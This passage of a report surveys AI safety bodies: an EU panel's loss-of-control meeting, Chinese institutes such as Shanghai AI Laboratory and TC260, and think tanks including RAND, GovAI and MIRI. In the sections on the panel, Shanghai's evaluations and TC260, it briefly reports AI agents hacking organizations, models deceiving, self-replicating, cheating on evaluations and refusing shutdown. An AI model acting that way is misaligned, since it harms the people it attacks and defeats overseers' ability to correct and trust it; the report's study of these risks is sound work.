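The panel has difficulty getting such information. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, must make the request, and at least a third of the members must authorize it. The rapporteur must show that the panel can't do the task without the information and is asking for no more than it needs. If the Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task see the documents, and only for a limited time. Members who look into a suspected problem on their own initiative may have no rapporteur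 yet, so they might have to build their case from public sources.

They also seem to do this work for free. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks the Office requested, but the regulation doesn't provide for pay when members start an alert themselves. A professor with a full-time job may be reluctant to spend weeks on an unpaid investigation and then persuade 30 colleagues to support it. The panel could make that support easier to get through its voting rules, which may include a "silence procedure", where members who don't object by a deadline usually count as agreeing.

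### The meeting on loss of control

The panel had held its first meeting by July 31, 2026. That month, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations during testing. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with "silence".

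On October 9 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of models. It also discussed recent technical developments in monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing and why) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems). The Commission's page lists these subjects but no conclusions.

The page, last updated on November 5, doesn't mention any qualified alert. This is only weak evidence that the panel hasn't issued one, because the regulation's list of documents to publish doesn't specifically include alerts, and the Commission can withhold confidential business information. The Office can also open an investigation without an alert, for example after a complaint or when its own staff find a problem.

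## State-affiliated institutions in China

China has no single equivalent of UK AISI. Several research institutes test models, a standards committee writes technical guidance, and an association represents some of these bodies abroad. They have ties to different parts of the state.

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", as DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains. A Chinese institute for AI safety may therefore study problems that a British or American one would leave to a cybersecurity agency.

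### Sponsors and clients

| Body | Tie to the state | Technical work | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Claims government support; parent ministry unclear | Workshops on evaluation and standards; its members test models | Chinese experts and officials who deal with foreign institutes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research center | Risk thresholds and tests of frontier models | Unclear; no single ministry |
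| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Part of the industry ministry | Model evaluations; work on company commitments | The industry ministry |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Acts as an institute for the city of Beijing | Benchmarks and tests of Chinese models | The city government |
| TC260 | Committee of the national standards administration | Standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator |

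CAICT published a framework for AI security in 2018, years before the first AI safety institute was founded. It also works with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the industry ministry guides. According to CSET's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a group of institutions led by China's economic planning agency set up the alliance in 2017. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed the alliance's safety commitments, a domestic version of the promises that frontier developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

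Beijing-AISI is harder to separate from related institutions because they share many of the same researchers. Its director, Zeng Yi, is also a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of safety tests that his team published in February 2026. Of the paper's 21 authors, 20 list Beijing-AISI as an affiliation, but 18 also list Zeng's laboratory at the Institute of Automation. Most also belong to the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment.

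Shanghai AI Laboratory has at least one formal link to the cybersecurity authorities. In October 2023 it became a founding member of an AI security committee at the China Cyberspace Security Association (Gao, *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*). Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which is also government-backed, and the national internet emergency response center, which later led the drafting of TC260's second framework. The committee has 58 members, so membership doesn't show that the regulator uses the laboratory's results.

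### Three readings of CnAISDA

CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. It has eight members: Tsinghua and Peking universities, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation, CAICT, and an industrial research center under the industry ministry. Beijing-AISI is not a member, although Zeng is closely involved in CnAISDA.

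In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA did not test models and seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. But the summit's official list of events called it the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute, and so did Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, in a newspaper article. The document CnAISDA presented in Paris also supports this description, since it called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The French and Indian institutes did not cover this subject in their announcements a month earlier.

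Others see CnAISDA as a channel for diplomacy. Its website was only in English, which is odd for a body with domestic work to do. Its English name also puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name. China was absent when the ten founding members of the international network of institutes met in November 2024, and DigiChina read CnAISDA as a bid to join the network, though China is still not a member.

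The third reading is that CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that its Chinese name means "network". Its address and phone number are Tsinghua's. Singer and colleagues write that several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to compete during 2024 to become the national institute. Forming a coalition let the government avoid choosing one of them.

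The evidence that CnAISDA is a coalition is the strongest, because it concerns how CnAISDA is built rather than its founders' hopes for it. That evidence also fits the view that CnAISDA serves a diplomatic role quite well, since a coalition without staff can still send people to meetings. The claim that CnAISDA is a counterpart to foreign institutes is the weakest if "counterpart" means a body that tests models. Several of its members do test models, though, so a foreign institute could compare methods with them.

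On July 18, 2026, CnAISDA held a closed workshop in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and cooperation, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). More than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, presented his team's work on automated evaluation, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a way to rate how mature an organization's safety practices are. The talks were technical, but the speakers presented research from their own institutions.

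CnAISDA may have competition as a diplomatic channel. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. At the same Shanghai conference, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to create that organization, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа's *Трябва да гарантираме, че ИИ винаги ще е под човешки контрол* (2026). After its workshop, CnAISDA still claimed to represent China in exchanges with other safety institutes. The two could coexist, with the new organization serving governments and CnAISDA serving researchers.

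CnAISDA's relationship to the government is the least understood thing about it. Singer and colleagues suggest that the economic planning agency may have supported it, but could not confirm this. They expect CnAISDA to matter mainly by raising the standing of its members, who already advise the leadership.

### Shanghai's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most detailed work. In 2025 it released a framework for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning, usually a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome.

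An evaluator judges whether a scenario is realistic by considering where the model will run, who or what could cause the harm, and which abilities the harm requires. For example, a model that can break into hospital networks is more dangerous if criminals can use it without supervision than if a company checks every request.

The result puts a model in one of three zones. A model in the green zone can go into routine use with monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is lower.

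Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports on 18 models available by July 10, 2025. Eight came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the others came from American companies and France's Mistral. The laboratory first measured the models' general abilities on 12 benchmarks, partly with Inspect, UK AISI's free software. It then tested them in seven risk areas and found that no model crossed a red line.

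*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the areas with 13 newer models. Eight were again Chinese, but they now came from six companies.

| Risk area | Results in July 2025 | Update in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line | 17 harder scenarios added |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most models might be in the yellow zone | None |
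| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow | 1% to 5% of bad training data was enough to make models dishonest on other subjects |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents picked up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools |
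| Self-replication | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow | New scenario in which the agent faces being shut down |
| Collusion between agents | Not rated | None |

The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological risk, because they had enough biological knowledge or refused too rarely. It wanted detailed studies of how an attacker would use the models before concluding that they had crossed it.

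The persuasion results in the 2026 update may be a poor guide to how people would react, because they measure how far one model could shift another model's opinions. The laboratory also trained models to resist such persuasion, and the best result reduced the shift in opinion by 62% with no loss of general ability.

In the cyber tests, models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but failed those that required long planning. They also tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their mistakes. This finding was soon outdated, as UK AISI reported two months later that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack. The laboratory had chosen from models available by the end of January, so, like most researchers without early access, it was testing an earlier generation.

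Liu and colleagues also tested defenses. In one method, an AI "red team" attacks a system while a "blue team" repairs it, and repeated rounds led to more successful repairs. Simpler measures did worse, and reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against unsafe behavior they had learned.

The laboratory set the thresholds, ran the tests and decided which zone each model belonged in. An outside check would make the results more convincing and would be fairly easy to do for the open-weight models. The overview in the 2026 update also describes each test but omits the zone ratings given in the 2025 overview, so readers can't see at a glance whether the results have worsened.

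### Lines for models that anyone can download

For the yellow zone, the second version of the Shanghai framework relies on measures such as checking users' identities, filtering requests and overseeing where a model runs. A developer cannot apply any of these once it publishes the model's weights, and many leading Chinese models are open-weight.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a companion document on managing the risks of open-weight models, written by Concordia AI with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Under the framework, a developer should first estimate what a well-resourced attacker could do with the model after removing its safeguards, for example by training it further on harmful material. The developer should then set lower warning thresholds than it would for a closed model. The document also adds a fourth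 factor, society's ability to withstand an attack, so the same model could be acceptable in one year and too dangerous in another.

For yellow-zone models, the companion recommends releasing in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A red-zone model should not be released. If a developer discovers the danger after publication, it can't take the model back.

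Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the available safeguards are weak. Even after the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge were applied, researchers have recovered that knowledge by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better, but an attacker can still supply the missing information later.

A company that makes its money from open models helped write these rules, and its interests may have influenced them. The companion requires only light checks for a model well below the closed frontier, which could suit a company that is usually some months behind. Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. But they warn that small increases in risk that each look acceptable can add up, so they want developers to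 review their thresholds.

### TC260 and its annual framework

TC260 works closer to the regulator than Shanghai AI Laboratory does, and has released a new version of its safety framework every September since 2024. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal from 2023, so it had a foreign policy purpose from the start.

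Accounts of who wrote the second version differ mainly in emphasis. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) credits the Chinese government, working with research organizations and companies. *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (MLex, 2025) reports that the national emergency response center led the drafting under the CAC's guidance.

The second version kept the first's structure of principles, a list of risks, technical measures and safety guidelines. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the main changes were a finer classification of risks and the idea of grading them, so that greater dangers call for stricter measures. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The Communist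 Party's longstanding concern with controlling information content remained.

TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology center to help draft the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, according to an official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). Both organizations are close to the CAC, the regulator that will use the document. A Korean analysis, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies among the drafters.

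This version treats AI agents and robots as separate sources of risk for the first time. It calls for organizations to give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve dangerous actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it. OhmyNews compares this to managing an employee from hiring to departure. It also has five grades of risk and discusses real cases of models that cheated on evaluations or refused to shut down.

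### From framework to binding rule

TC260's framework is a technical document that companies don't have to follow, so its influence depends on what other bodies do with it. In the official design, the framework leads to national standards and then to detailed rules for each industry, which companies apply according to the level of risk.

In practice, this order isn't always followed. China had already issued a national document on agents' identities, GB/Z 185-2026, before the third framework came out. The "Z" marks it as guidance, so it isn't compulsory either. Standards can also start in industry. Tang Ning of a cybersecurity industry alliance told the state media outlet 央广网 that trade groups could bring users and security companies together to write a group standard, which might later become an industry or national one (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, "What version 3.0 focuses on", 2026).

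A voluntary standard becomes binding in effect when a regulator uses it to decide whether a company has met a legal duty. China's 2023 rules on generative AI create such a duty by requiring providers to carry out safety assessments, mostly to prevent politically sensitive output. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators inspect a sample. Technical researchers could have a lot of influence on third-party verification because it requires someone to design the tests.

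Geopolitechs argues that the annual updates let the CAC keep its influence without passing new laws. This is plausible because a yearly document can keep up with the technology better than a statute, and companies that expect a future rule have a reason to prepare for it.

China's government also uses the framework in diplomacy. A foreign ministry spokesman mentioned it one day after the third version appeared, when reporters asked about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

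### What state affiliation permits and discourages

Researchers at state-affiliated institutions can study catastrophic risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes on deception, self-replication and loss of control, and names the Chinese models it tests. At a state-backed conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao warned that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI.

State affiliation also makes some subjects easier to justify than they would be elsewhere. Research on detecting AI-written political rumors, for example, should find a sponsor easily. The third TC260 framework covers threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. It also classifies foreign export controls as a safety risk, since they can cut off supplies. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put political security first in his list of six AI risks, ahead of cyberattacks,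 leaks and military uses, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*.

What state affiliation discourages is harder to establish. None of Shanghai AI Laboratory's seven areas covers censorship or surveillance by the state, but that alone proves little, because UK AISI has also ruled out work on freedom of speech and the US institute's mandate doesn't include it. Chinese law and university leadership are better reasons to expect caution. The 2023 rules require companies to suppress some political content, so a state institute that measured this suppression as a harm would be criticizing the law. University presidents are generally party officials, according to Singer and colleagues, and their research priorities tend to follow national ones.

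A lack of publications can also have other causes. In late 2024, officials said nothing publicly about a national institute for months while people in Beijing and Shanghai argued over who should lead it. CnAISDA's 2026 workshop was closed, and the public summary gives the speakers' subjects but hardly any of their findings. CAICT, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory have tested models for risks ranging from damage to China's image to advice on dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues sometimes found the quality of this testing hard to judge.

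Foreign policy also limits Chinese researchers. BAAI is on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to it and may put off American partners. BAAI has still worked with Singapore on attacking models to find their weaknesses.

Shanghai AI Laboratory writes its technical reports in English, but officials make some of the frankest statements about shortcomings in the Chinese-language press, where people who read only English can miss them. According to 央广网, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology center, told state television in September 2026 that China still lacked routine professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

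## Think tanks with technical teams

A think tank has no legal authority, so its researchers can influence policy only if someone in government or at an AI company wants their advice. They therefore have to put technical findings into terms that this person can use. For example, a model's score on a biology test is little use to an official who needs to know how likely an attack is and how much to spend on preventing it.

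RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) both do this kind of translation, but they fund it differently. RAND is a large American research organization, founded just after the Second World War, that works mostly for government clients. GovAI is much smaller, is funded by donations, and puts a lot of effort into training people who then work elsewhere.

### RAND's clients and donors

In November 2025 RAND announced the merger of two of its centers, one on technology and security and one on biological threats, into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). CAST's researchers estimate how much computing power and electricity advanced AI needs, study how to secure frontier models, and draft policy options. They are also developing "AI analysts" to do some of the center's research. CAST and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, run a project called Canary on the risks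 of frontier models. RAND's *Center on AI, Security, and Technology Staff* lists separate CAST heads for AI policy, AI security, and AI and biology, so policy analysts and technical specialists work under one director, Sella Nevo.

RAND as a whole took in $469.7 million in the 2025 financial year, according to its *How We're Funded*. About 71% came from US federal agencies, 19% from foundations and other donors, and less than 1% from companies. CAST's funding mix is probably quite different, because donors support much of its research and its staff start many of the projects themselves.

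Researchers on a government contract write for a reader who has asked for their answer. For example, RAND (2025) reports that the US Army wanted to know how best to pair soldiers with AI-guided machines. The researchers warned that trust would be the main difficulty and advised the Army to start the machines on simple tasks, much as it would with a new recruit. The drawback is that the client chooses the topic.

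Some contracts also involve classified information. RAND runs four federally funded research and development centers, which are independent bodies that do research for the US government, and its clients include the National Security Agency. Work for an intelligence agency usually requires staff with security clearances. Cleared researchers can check an estimate against classified information, but they may not be able to publish the result, and colleagues without clearance can't review it. CAST's donor-funded work is probably easier to publish, though its researchers have to rely on public sources and whatever companies tell them.

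Donations let RAND study problems that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. One example is CAST's work on "mirror life", a potential form of life built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Mirror life might endanger people, animals and plants, but nobody has made it, so it would be hard to find a government agency with a budget for dealing with it.

### A RAND study for people who write strategies

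Matan Chorev, who directs the RAND division that includes CAST, was previously second in command of the US State Department's policy planning staff. He and his colleague Salman Ahmed examined whether rapid progress in AI undermines a common assumption in foreign policy, that many countries will soon be able to act more independently of the great powers.

Chorev describes in RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026) how he and Ahmed mapped the capabilities a state would need to turn AI into national power. They found that developing frontier AI takes chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy, and that no emerging power has all five. The gap between emerging powers and the great powers is therefore likely to grow. The United States and China will also find it harder than they hoped to dominate others through AI, because they still depend on foreign resources and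 markets.

The study is written for government planners and tests whether they can keep an assumption that is already in their strategies. A computer scientist would more likely have estimated how much computing power each country could obtain by 2030. That estimate would help an official decide how many chips to buy, but it would be less useful for deciding whether the whole strategy still makes sense. Chorev's summary contains no figures, so a planner in India or Brazil learns which way the gap is moving but not how fast.

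The conclusion also depends on how much a country gains from developing frontier AI itself. The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so an emerging power could download one and get much of the benefit, although it would still need chips and electricity to run it.

### GovAI: out of the university

GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016 and a similar program at Oxford in 2017. According to GovAI, the Oxford program became GovAI in 2018, as part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and left the university in 2021 to become a nonprofit. For its first few years as a nonprofit, it operated under the legal authority of a charity, Effective Ventures. In 2025, its first full year as an independent organization, GovAI moved its main office from Oxford to central London and ran its first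 fellowship in Washington.

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, according to its annual report (GovAI 2026). This is more than the US institute receives in a year. About 60% of GovAI's spending went on staff costs, including payments to fellows. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people during the year, and the whole organization had 40 full-time staff at year's end.

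The fellowships last three months. Each fellow does a supervised research project of their own choice, attends seminars and meets people who work in the field. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and took 81 fellows, or about one in 220 applicants. (The director's introduction to the same report gives 74 fellows, or about one in 243.) GovAI also gives longer positions to about 15 researchers a year and lends some of them to government bodies, which in 2025 included the British technology ministry that then housed UK AISI.

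About 60% of former GovAI fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Recent fellows have gone to UK AISI, the US Senate, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several think tanks. GovAI's alumni, affiliates and staff have also worked at the EU AI Office and the White House, according to a GovAI job-board notice (2026). A UK AISI report and a Google DeepMind safety policy may therefore be the work of former colleagues.

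The 60% figure is weak evidence of how much the fellowship helps, because people who can beat more than 200 other applicants would often have found good jobs anyway. GovAI could learn more by comparing the careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place with those of fellows who narrowly got in.

GovAI also teaches the people it wants to advise. From September to December 2026, it is running an evening course in Washington for congressional and executive branch staff and think-tank researchers. Participants spend about five hours a week studying how developers build AI systems, what chips and energy those systems need, and what regulation Congress and the states have proposed. GovAI serves dinner but tries to keep the cost to $20 a head, because federal employees have to check with their ethics offices before accepting a meal.

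### From a biology test to a death toll

Several frontier developers test whether their models have biological skills that an attacker could misuse. Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI in December 2025, examines what such test results imply about the risk of an actual attack. It uses a simple model that combines historical cases, experts' estimates and the frequency of comparable events.

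The calculation works as follows:

1. Suppose that AI increases the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. Suppose that it also helps them plan an attack.
2. The yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is a change from about once in 670 years to once in 100.
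3. The higher probability is equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or a loss of about $100 billion.

These figures imply an average of roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and a value of about $8 million per life. The yearly average could mislead a hurried reader because it spreads the enormous toll of a rare epidemic over many years in which nobody would die.

Righetti's work is most useful to companies and officials who have to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and GovAI plans further research on biological risk to help set these thresholds. Righetti therefore expresses the result in deaths and dollars, because an official can compare $100 billion, but not a test score, with the cost of a safeguard. A biologist writing for other biologists would more likely have run an experiment on one step, such as whether novices can grow a virus with a model's help.

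The 10 percentage points are an assumption, so the study doesn't establish that any model increases the risk this much. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the report and arrived at similar medians, with a lot of uncertainty. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the report already contained Righetti's estimate, which may have influenced theirs.

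Advice like this can also become outdated quickly. In another 2025 study, Righetti and other researchers asked experts when language models would reach certain biological capabilities, and found that models had already passed thresholds the experts had not expected until after 2030.

### A smaller think tank without clients

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) doesn't have its own legal and administrative structure. According to IAPS, Rethink Priorities, a think tank in California, handles its operations, and IAPS is accountable to Rethink Priorities' board. GovAI had a similar arrangement with Effective Ventures in its early days. Such an arrangement lets a small team spend its time on research, but gives another organization's board the final say.

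IAPS takes money only from philanthropic organizations and individual donors, so its researchers have no government client who sets their questions or could give them access to data and secrets. They can still do useful work without that access. For example, the IAPS proposal that the international network of AI institutes should pay for a joint secretariat required knowledge of how such bodies work, but no access to models.

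A think tank can also recruit people who combine policy and technical experience. Calvin Duff, one of IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, built neural networks at a NASA research center, then spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, and came to IAPS from a GovAI fellowship.

### Do think tanks favor questions a government can act on?

Think-tank researchers need a willing reader, so they probably prefer questions that the current government can act on. RAND's account of its own work largely supports this. RAND says its research topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests" and promises "actionable insights", although it does not advocate specific policies.

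A RAND study of drones in the US Army, for example, found that some units had little experience with drones, partly because their leaders worried about losing or damaging them. The Pentagon later directed units to train with drones more and overcome their "risk aversion". It may have had other reasons for doing so, but it was clearly ready to act on the question.

GovAI has no such clients, yet much of its recent American work also follows the government's interests. It has published on how the Labor Department could carry out its part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and on whether data centers are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. In the data-center study, Amelia Michael compared the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt site in each country and found similar totals. American sites have cheaper energy but higher construction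 costs and slower permits.

This is useful to an official who wants to keep data centers in the country, because it suggests that companies are going abroad for other reasons, such as subsidies. But the estimates were provisional, because nobody had yet built a data center that large in the Emirates. The model also leaves out differences in how long very large sites wait for a grid connection, and avoiding that wait may be the main reason American companies are going abroad.

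GovAI has also changed how it describes the problem. In its annual report for 2023, GovAI (2023) recalled that the heads of leading AI companies had signed a letter suggesting that future systems could threaten human survival. In the introduction to the 2025 report, the director asks first how decision-makers can get valuable AI systems developed quickly and adopted widely, and then how they can protect the public. GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* lists "barriers to innovation" among the team's areas of expertise. This wording would appeal to the Trump administration, but it could also simply reflect that far more people were using AI by then. GovAI still planned to publish studies in 2026 on how attackers could use AI against the electrical grid.

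Other work does not look like a response to what governments want now. Seven of the 28 publications that GovAI lists for 2025 are about AI agents, and only one of the seven has an existing law in its title. The best known, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, proposes shared technical systems that would link an agent's actions to a responsible person and help detect and undo harm. Governments and companies would have to build most of these systems from scratch.

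RAND has a center for the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The center has run hundreds of "Day After" games, in which officials, company leaders and academics respond to a global disruption caused by advanced AI, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. The format suits officials, who may remember bad decisions they made in a game better than a long report. Governments can't act on such a disruption yet, but the researchers also ask what governments should be planning for now.

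The claim therefore holds well for work that government clients pay for. When donors fund the work, researchers can choose more distant subjects, and the government of the day probably influences how they present the work more than whether they do it.

### Do funders steer the agenda?

The grantmakers whose funding allows this freedom have their own interests. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until recently, and Longview Philanthropy each fund both RAND and GovAI. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million, while the next two funders combined had given less than $1 million, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. GovAI gives no breakdown by funder for 2025.

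Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND show how a funder might steer a think tank's work. It first gave $5.5 million for a technology policy training program and a research fund. In October 2023 it gave another $10.5 million, part of which went to a new center for China studies, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. It later gave $2.5 million and $6 million, and the larger gift went to one of the two centers that later became CAST.

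RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decided how to spend all four gifts, which kept the funder out of individual projects. But Open Philanthropy made the gifts under its program on potential risks from advanced AI, and it explained that Matheny's earlier work on technology and security had impressed it. A funder doesn't need to direct the spending if it has chosen someone who shares its priorities.

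The three organizations have different protections against undue influence.

| | RAND | GovAI | IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | US federal agencies | Foundations and individual donors | Foundations and individual donors |
| Money from companies | $2.9 million in 2025 | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Stated safeguards | Staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure of conflicts | Staff with moderate or strong conflicts stay out of the decision; no donations that might compromise independence | No funding that might compromise independence |

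RAND's *Research Integrity* describes its safeguards and the quality review that its reports go through. GovAI set out its safeguards in a policy it wrote while Effective Ventures still sponsored the organization, so some details may have changed. RAND's corporate clients included the Dutch business of Microsoft, which develops AI models, though the contract may not have involved AI.

In reply to the charge of donor influence, RAND says that donors and grantors to its AGI center have "no influence over research findings or recommendations". This may well be true, but it doesn't cover the choice of research questions. A donor who pays for ten studies of biological weapons and none of unemployment can decide which subjects officials hear about without changing any findings.

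Health research shows why the distinction matters. A 2023 workshop at the US National Academies discussed how sponsors can affect a study's scope, questions, design and reporting, according to *National Academies report examines sponsor influence on health research*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The workshop was especially concerned with corporate sponsors, who often have a product to sell. Coefficient Giving doesn't, so it has less reason to want a particular result, but its view about which risks matter most is enough to influence the choice of subject.

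The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) reports one workshop speaker's argument that disclosure improves advice only where professional norms put the client, patient or reader first. If the same is true of think tanks, RAND's public list of funders is more valuable when researchers there already feel that they owe officials an honest answer.

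The best objection to the idea that funders steer research is that the researchers were interested in these subjects first. Dafoe's group began work in 2016 on the premise that AI might transform the world, a premise GovAI itself calls speculative for the time. Funders who shared this belief then supported the group. On this account, nobody at GovAI had to change their mind to please a donor, and their shared priorities are another case of self-selection.

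This is a good defense of the individual researchers, but it doesn't show that funders have no effect on the field. Suppose three equally good groups study AI and terrorism, AI and unemployment, and AI and racial bias, and a large donor supports only the first. After a few years, the first group has 40 staff, a fellowship and an office in Washington, while the other two still have three people each. All the researchers have studied what they wanted to, but the advice that reaches government has shifted towards terrorism. GovAI's own agenda includes a sizable program on jobs and the economy, so its donors evidently don't confine it to catastrophic risks.

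A ban on corporate donations leaves other ties to companies in place. Dafoe continued for a time to chair GovAI's advisory board after he became head of long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind, and GovAI acknowledged that such dual roles needed careful attention. He is not on its current board, whose five members are mostly academics and policy researchers. But GovAI still advises frontier developers on their safety frameworks, and some of its fellows go on to work for those developers. A fellow who hopes for a job at Google DeepMind has a reason to soften criticism of the company's safety policy, even though the company has never paid GovAI for the work.

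## Alignment nonprofits that founded governance teams

GovAI has studied the politics of AI since its founding. A few other nonprofits took up governance only after years of technical work on AI safety, and their earlier conclusions and skills still influence which questions they study. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, changed the most. It worked on alignment for about twenty years, came to believe that researchers would not solve the problem in time, and now campaigns for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI.

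### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI had reversed course once before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that he had been completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003, according to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. In 2017 it began an engineering-heavy research program. In 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that this program had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

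MIRI started governance research in 2023 because it had become more pessimistic about alignment and a bit more hopeful about governments (MIRI, 2024). The alignment field had made little progress, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected. That year, the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. At a Senate forum, also in 2023, Chuck Schumer asked the attendees, including MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

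One reader of the update disputed the first judgment, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment. The reader argued that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. Physicists in the late 1800s similarly spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted. A defender of MIRI replied that without the premise that alignment would come too late, they would be much less keen on government intervention. MIRI's case for a halt therefore depends heavily on a forecast about alignment research that its governance researchers mostly take as given.

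### The governance team

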